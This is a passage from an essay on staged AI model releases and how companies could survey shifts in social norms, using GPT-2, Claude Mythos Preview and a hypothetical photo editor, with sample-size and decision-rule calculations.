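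The reply depends on a careful company's rules spreading to its competitors, and there is little sign of that here. Three months after Sora's launch, Grok began altering photographs of strangers in public, with no step for asking the person pictured. xAI had evidently not copied OpenAI's approach to consent, and The Decoder's account of the image rules suggests that any pressure between the two companies came from xAI.

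The number of people the less careful company can reach also matters. Face search stayed fairly rare while only small companies offered it. If OpenAI's only rivals in video had been small websites, holding Sora back might have kept fake videos of real people rare too. But xAI had a social network and Google was also developing video models, so OpenAI could have delayed the spread of realistic AI video only briefly. Releasing Sora early therefore gave people only a few extra months to prepare.

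Altman's claim that nothing else works is too strong. Two Harvard students made many people aware of face recognition glasses with a demonstration, without releasing a finished product to millions of people. OpenAI could have published fake videos of consenting actors and explained how it made them. This would have drawn less attention than an app at the top of Apple's chart, but it would have warned people about fake video without also giving them a feed full of other people making it.

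## Using evidence about norms in release decisions

Six years before Sora, OpenAI had tried to learn from a gradual release of its text model GPT-2. It published the model in four sizes during 2019, partly to give AI researchers time to develop norms about publishing powerful models. In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, gave a new model only to selected organisations. Two months later it released a model of the same class to everyone, with extra safeguards. Both companies gathered evidence between stages, but their announcements report no surveys of what people considered acceptable. A staged release leaves time for such surveys if the company decides beforehand what to ask and how to use the answers.

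### GPT-2's four sizes

Larger versions of GPT-2 wrote more convincing text, so OpenAI published a small one first. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the company hoped this would give it time to test for bias and prepare for misuse, and give society time to adapt. The table gives each version's number of parameters, the values a model learns in training.

| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI did around that stage |
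|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Began discussing publication norms with other organisations |
| May | 355 million | Published samples of larger models' text, so that others could work on detecting it |
| August | 774 million | Had four research organisations study this version and the unpublished full one |
| November | 1.5 billion | Completed the plan as a "test case" for other developers |

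Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text. The version released in May scored 6.07 out of 10, the August version 6.72 and the full version 6.91. OpenAI wrote that the small increase from the August version to the full one made it more inclined to release the full model. The same reasoning could mislead a company that is tracking norms. If it compares each stage only with the one before, it can miss a large change made up of several small ones. It should also compare each stage with the norms that existed before the first release.

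OpenAI did not decide in advance what findings would stop it from releasing the full GPT-2 model. In August, it wrote only that a partner's findings, or misuse of the version already published, "could change" its plan. By November, another partner had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, a rate the company thought too low to rely on the detector alone. But OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse, and it released the model. Without a limit set beforehand, people could use the same results to defend either releasing the model or withholding it.

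The evidence about publication norms was thinner. OpenAI could cite two groups that had adopted similar staged releases, and its talks with the Partnership on AI, of which it was a member. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, many critics thought OpenAI had damaged academic norms of openness, while people in AI policy mostly welcomed the attempt. A survey at the start and end of 2019 could have asked AI researchers whether it is right to withhold a model and whether they thought most of their colleagues would agree that it is. If only the answers to the second question had changed, researchers would have believed that views in their field had shifted when they had not.

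### The selected users of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks on them. Nolan (2026) reports that the company feared such a model would make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely. Anthropic therefore offered the model through its *Project Glasswing* programme to organisations such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 others that maintain critical software.

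Each stage had a different purpose. Before giving staff wide access to an early version, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage the company's systems. The partners then looked for flaws in their software. Anthropic promised in its *System Card* (2026) that findings about the model would inform later releases and their safeguards. *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's plan to try new safeguards first on a less risky model. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations, including water and power suppliers.

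Anthropic followed with a general release on 9 June, under the name Claude Fable 5. It had made this conditional on safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. Outside testers had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal way around the safeguards and found none, although British government testers had made some progress towards one. When the safeguards detect a risky request, a weaker model answers instead and the user is notified.

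Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company wanted to "spur institutions toward operating norms" suited to a world of cheap, powerful hacking tools. It reports that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Many partners were also using the model to write patches and to check software before release, so their practices had begun to change. The announcement does not report whether they had also come to expect faster repairs from other companies. Anthropic could have tested this by surveying the first partners in April and again in May, with the 150 organisations that joined in June as a comparison group. It could have asked both groups how fast a company should fix a serious flaw and how fast they thought others did. The comparison would have been imperfect, since Anthropic did not choose the first partners at random.

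The two releases also differed in whether the company could withdraw a model after releasing it. OpenAI could not recall GPT-2's weights (its parameters) once it had published them, so at each stage it could withhold only the next size. Anthropic could cut off access to its models because they ran on servers that it or its cloud partners controlled. On 12 June, after the US government had barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. It restored access on 1 July.

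### What current rules cover

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) deals with catastrophic risks, with thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research. It does not mention social norms, and it leaves other concerns to Anthropic's usage policy and research on societal impacts. But Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview for reasons other than this policy's requirements. A developer worried about norms could likewise delay a release without first adding norms to its framework.

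OpenAI also ties its most formal release decisions to severe risks. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model with certain dangerous capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how its practices fit new laws. It covers catastrophic risks as California's law defines them and systemic risks as the EU's AI Act defines them. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes developers' frameworks as a foundation for both laws and for New York's RAISE Act.

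The EU law may allow regulators to use evidence about norms, because its definition of systemic risk includes reasonably foreseeable negative effects on fundamental rights or on society as a whole. A regulator could argue that a model has such an effect if it leads people to think that others accept sexual deepfakes. The regulator would have to show that the model caused this change, and none of the studies of Grok described earlier could show that.

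### Surveys before and after access

Suppose a company plans to release a photo editor that can put real people into realistic invented scenes, and wants to know how it will affect norms at universities. It could proceed like this:

1. Name the use at issue. "Making a realistic fake picture of a friend without asking, and showing it to others" is specific enough. "Using AI for pictures" is not, because people may become stricter about one use and more lenient about another, as British students did with AI explanations and pasted text.
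2. Before announcing the editor, survey students about what they have done in the past month, how many others they think have done it, whether they think most others would approve, and how right or wrong they find it themselves.
3. Draw lots among the universities that want the editor. Half get it now and half get it three months later.
4. Survey both halves again, in the same words, just before the second half gets access.
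5. Open the next stage, wait, alter the editor or withdraw it, according to a rule written before the first survey.

The baseline survey has to come before the announcement because news coverage can change people's answers, as it may have done in the first polls about Napster. Both surveys should also ask whether students make such pictures with another company's tool.

The four answers matter separately because they call for different responses:

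| What rises more at universities with access | Likely explanation | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| Only the number of people who do it | The act has become easier | Ordinary safeguards against misuse |
| Guesses about how many do it, but not the true number | Users are more visible than non-users | Make outputs less visible, or publish the true number |
| The belief that others approve, but not people's own approval | Pluralistic ignorance may be developing | Publish what people really think |
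| People's own approval as well | The norm itself is changing | Ask the people in the pictures what they think before going further |

Three months may be too short. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that staged releases have no standard length, and that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. Competition limits how long a company will wait. When Anthropic expanded its programme in June, it expected many rivals to have similar models within six to twelve months. A company could run two surveys three months apart in that time, but not a study of whether attitudes change over several years.

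### How many people to ask

A survey that is too small will miss most real changes. Suppose that 25 percent of students think most others would approve, and the company wants to detect a rise to 30 percent. By convention, researchers accept a 5 percent chance of a false alarm (the significance level) and want an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise that really happened (the power). For a simple comparison of two groups, the number of people in each is

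*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares, 0.25 and 0.30. The number 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. The terms in square brackets add up to 0.1875 + 0.21 = 0.3975, and the squared difference is 0.0025. The result is about 1,250 people per group.

A difference-in-differences needs more respondents because chance affects all four of its measurements (with and without access, before and after). If the share is 25 percent in three of them and 30 percent in the fourth, the terms in brackets become 3 × 0.1875 + 0.21 = 0.7725, and each measurement needs about 2,420 people. That is roughly 9,700 completed questionnaires, almost four times as many as the simple comparison needs.

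| Rise to detect | People per group, simple comparison | People per cell, difference-in-differences |
|---|---|---|
| 25% to 27% | 7,550 | 14,900 |
| 25% to 30% | 1,250 | 2,420 |
| 25% to 35% | 330 | 620 |

Even these numbers are large enough only if students' answers are independent of one another, but students at the same university share newspapers, scandals and friends. The comparison cancels out lasting differences between universities, but not the effects of local events between the two surveys. If such events account for 2 percent of the variation in answers, and researchers question 50 students at each university, the required number of students is multiplied by 1 + 49 × 0.02, or 1.98. Each cell then needs about 4,800 students from 96 universities. If a company compared only two cities, it could not rule out that something else had happened in one of them, however many people it surveyed.

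Surveying the same people twice would reduce the number of answers researchers need, because a person's second answer tends to resemble the first. If the correlation between the two is 0.5, they need about half as many. But some people drop out, and taking the first survey may affect how people answer the second, as Svensson and Larsson feared.

The company also has to choose one main measure. If it treated a significant change in any of the four answers as a warning, and the four varied independently, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or 19 percent. The belief that others approve is a sensible choice for the photo editor, because experiments by Deutchman and colleagues suggest that it changes sooner than people's own views, and because people weigh it when deciding whether to show a fake picture to friends.

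### Deciding from the result

A result that is not statistically significant does not show that a release is harmless. With 80 percent power, the survey will miss one in five real five-point rises, and a company that wanted to go ahead could make a miss more likely by surveying fewer people. A better rule uses the 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well. With 2,420 independent answers in each cell, the interval extends about 3.5 points on either side of the estimate.

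Suppose the company decides beforehand that it will not accept a rise of five points in perceived approval:

| Interval for the effect on perceived approval | Example | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely below 5 points | −2.5 to 4.5 | Open the next stage |
| Includes both 0 and 5 | −0.5 to 6.5 | Keep access as it is and survey more people |
| Entirely above 0, but includes 5 | 1.5 to 8.5 | Alter the editor and survey again |
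| Entirely above 5 | 5.5 to 12.5 | Withdraw the editor |

Under this rule, an editor with no effect would pass on the first attempt about four times in five, and one that raised perceived approval by five points would pass about one time in forty. A small survey produces a wide interval, which delays the release.

The five-point limit depends on how much harm the use does and how many people might take it up, and a company cannot derive it from statistics. A company might tolerate no detectable rise for sexual deepfakes, but might not set a limit for polishing job applications.

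### When access in one group affects another

Students at universities without the editor will still see its pictures on social media. If the pictures also lead them to think that others approve, the comparison understates the release's effect. Suppose perceived approval rises by five points where students have access, and by two points elsewhere because pictures have spread. The measured difference is three points, although the release caused both rises. Researchers would need about 6,800 people in each cell, instead of 2,420, to detect a three-point difference. The larger sample would make the estimate more precise, but still too low.

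The comparison can also overstate how much approval has grown where students have the editor. If students without access see only the most offensive pictures and conclude that most people disapprove, perceived approval falls in the comparison group, which widens the difference between the groups.

Researchers could measure this spillover by varying the share of students who get access at each university. They could give the editor to a random 20 percent of students at some universities and 80 percent at others, then compare the students without access at the two kinds of university. These students cannot use the editor themselves, so any difference in what they consider acceptable is probably due to the number of users around them. This method works for spillover within a university, but not for the effect of a picture that the whole country has seen.

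The groups also have to stay separate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended Fable 5 for everybody in June because it couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time. A photo editor limited to one region would have a similar problem with people who travel or disguise their location. Universities and employers can at least issue accounts to their own members. A leak can also end a stage. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days later, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* recounts.

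### Choosing what to change

A company that finds a worrying shift does not have to choose between full release and none. It can change several things, some of which are easier to reverse than others:

| Lever | What it mainly affects | Can the company reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets access | How many people can do it, and whom others see doing it | Yes, while the model stays on servers it controls |
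| What the tool refuses | How easy the act is | Yes, though users may already have moved to another tool |
| Whether outputs are public | How common the act looks | Only for new outputs, since people keep copies of old ones |
| What the default is | What people do without deciding anything | Yes, though users may object to losing it |
| What the company announces about others' use | What people believe about others | It can publish a correction, but not everybody will see it |
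| Whether to publish the weights | Who controls all of the above | No |

The toy model, *b* = (*a* + β*d*) / (1 − β), can be used to compare stricter refusals with private outputs. Stricter refusals lower *a*, the share of people who would act even if they thought nobody else did. Private outputs lower *d*, the amount by which people overestimate how many others act because outputs are visible. Suppose *a* is 0.04 and *d* is 0.10, stricter refusals halve *a*, and private outputs reduce *d* to zero. The table shows *b*, the share who act, when people respond weakly to others (β = 0.1) and strongly (β = 0.5).

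| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.6% | 18% |
| Stricter refusals | 3.3% | 14% |
| Private outputs | 4.4% | 8% |

Refusals reduce the activity more than private outputs do, unless people respond strongly to others. Refusals remove *a*/2 from the formula's numerator and private outputs remove β*d*, so with these numbers private outputs reduce the activity more when β is above 0.2. The experiments described earlier suggest lower values for everyday misdeeds, but β could be higher where people compete or want to impress their friends. A company could find out which version reduces the activity more by testing both before the full release.

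The model leaves out one drawback of private outputs: the people shown in them may not know they exist. Grok's public pictures made the abuse look common, but victims could see them and object. If a company hides outputs, it should give the people shown in them another way to find out and complain. Sora did this for people with cameos, who could see and delete other users' drafts that showed them.

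Users also learn less about norms from refusals when harmless requests are often refused. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's safeguards to catch many requests that were probably innocent, and after the June suspension it added a filter that flags ordinary programming work more often. This may be sensible for preventing cyberattacks, but a programmer whose routine work gets flagged will probably not conclude that most people disapprove of it. A company that wants users to learn about norms from its refusals has to keep them rare and give a specific reason for each.

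Defaults may influence norms even when the tool doesn't refuse any requests. The photo editor could send each finished picture to the person shown in it for approval, unless the user turns this off. Most users would then ask permission without having decided to, and others would see them do it. None of the experiments described here tested whether such a default changes what people think others approve of, so a company should measure its effect with a survey before relying on it.

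Announcements are the easiest way for a company to influence norms, and the easiest to misuse. When a company boasts that its users have made millions of pictures, it tells people that making them is common. It could instead report how few users make fakes of people who haven't agreed, if that is true. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. It meant to reassure customers about inconvenience, but they can also infer that most sessions never touch the restricted subjects. Outsiders usually can't check such numbers, so an auditor should confirm them. Even a true number can backfire if it shows that misuse is more common than people had guessed.

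### If people could get it elsewhere

Withholding a tool may still affect norms when competitors can build it, because a copy kept in a laboratory does not show ordinary people that their neighbours use it. A company may nevertheless argue that withholding achieves nothing, since users will get the same capability from a competitor. Critics argued this about GPT-2, and MIT Technology Review reports that some researchers thought successful copies had made it pointless to withhold the model. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2, but nobody had publicly released a model of its full size.

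Whether people can already get a similar tool elsewhere should count for less in decisions about norms than in decisions about weapons. If a company withholds a model that could help someone build a weapon, one criminal with a competitor's model can still do the damage. A norm depends on how many people take part and who sees them, so a popular app can change it even when a determined user could already do the same thing on an obscure website. Face search, for example, existed on such sites for years without becoming ordinary.

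A staggered release, in which some students get the editor before others, directly measures part of the release's effect on norms. Students in both groups can use competitors' tools, so if perceived approval rises by five points where the editor is available and by three where it isn't, the release accounts for two of the five points, assuming no spillover between the groups. The comparison misses any effect the release has by encouraging competitors to launch similar tools, because those tools would affect both groups.

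The argument also becomes circular when every company uses it. Anthropic's policy has a procedure that could be adapted for norms. It applies to "marginal risk analysis", the argument that a company's own systems add relatively little to the danger that other AI systems already pose. When such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and a separate trust must both approve the company's risk report, which must compare competitors' models and safeguards. A company that made this argument about norms could similarly be required to name the competing tool, say how many people use it, and publish both the total change in norms and its own share of that change.

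### Who decides which norms count?

Jang's objection to AI companies' employees acting as arbiters is also a good reason not to let companies manage what people find acceptable, because a company that surveys norms and adjusts its products accordingly could gain a good deal of power over those norms. But a company influences norms anyway when it chooses a default or makes outputs public, and measuring that influence lets other people see it and object.

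Evidence about norms should count mainly when a use harms people who have not agreed to it. For example, if students come to think that everyone shares fake pictures of friends, that belief harms the people in the pictures. But a company should not delay a release because students might come to think that everyone asks a chatbot for dinner recipes, since that gives other people little reason to complain. Even for harmful uses, the evidence is too weak to justify a permanent ban on its own. A company can reasonably use it to decide how fast to expand access, whether to make outputs public and which default to set, because the company can revise those decisions when better evidence arrives.

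A rise in approval can also be an improvement. Programmers whose colleagues think less of them for using AI, even though their code is identical to code written without it, would benefit if the practice became acceptable. Blind people would benefit if others stopped objecting to glasses that describe their surroundings. The survey doesn't show whether a change is good or bad, so the company must explain at the start why it considers a use harmful, without appealing to popularity. It should also report affected people's answers separately, because an average would hide the conflict if users became more relaxed about fake pictures but the friends shown in them did not.

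The same company should not choose the question, run the survey and apply the rule. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* proposes a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access, so that auditors can publish unflattering results without fear of losing that access. The board could also draw the lots, hold the written rule and commission the surveys. To review its risk reports, Anthropic looks for outsiders whose income and success do not depend entirely on companies like it, and a survey firm should meet the same standard.

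Respondents can also distort the result, because students who want the editor have a reason to understate likely misuse and opponents have a reason to exaggerate it. The board could keep the decision rule sealed until after the second survey, although students might still guess the survey's purpose. The board could also check what people say they have done against the company's usage records, and list experiments could help with uses that the company cannot see. But list experiments need far larger samples than direct questions do, because people's answers about the other statements on the list add chance variation.

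### Restrictions that attract attention

A company that announces a model is too dangerous to release also tells people what the model can do. Attackers as well as defenders learned from reports about Mythos Preview that AI could find serious flaws in every major operating system. OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 may have encouraged some researchers to reproduce it, though others were working on similar models and would probably have continued anyway. Nobody can tell how much attention either model would have received if its maker had simply released it.

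Publicity about a tool withheld as dangerous does less harm to norms than releasing the tool would. People learn that something is possible and that the tool's maker thinks it dangerous, but they do not see other people doing it. The announcement may even start a public argument through which people learn what others think.

Whether to announce a restriction depends on what people can do with the information. Software companies could use the news about Mythos Preview to prepare, and Anthropic gave some of them a way to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. If OpenAI announced that its next image generator could undress strangers but that the company had blocked the feature, the people most likely to act on the news would be those looking for a tool without the block.
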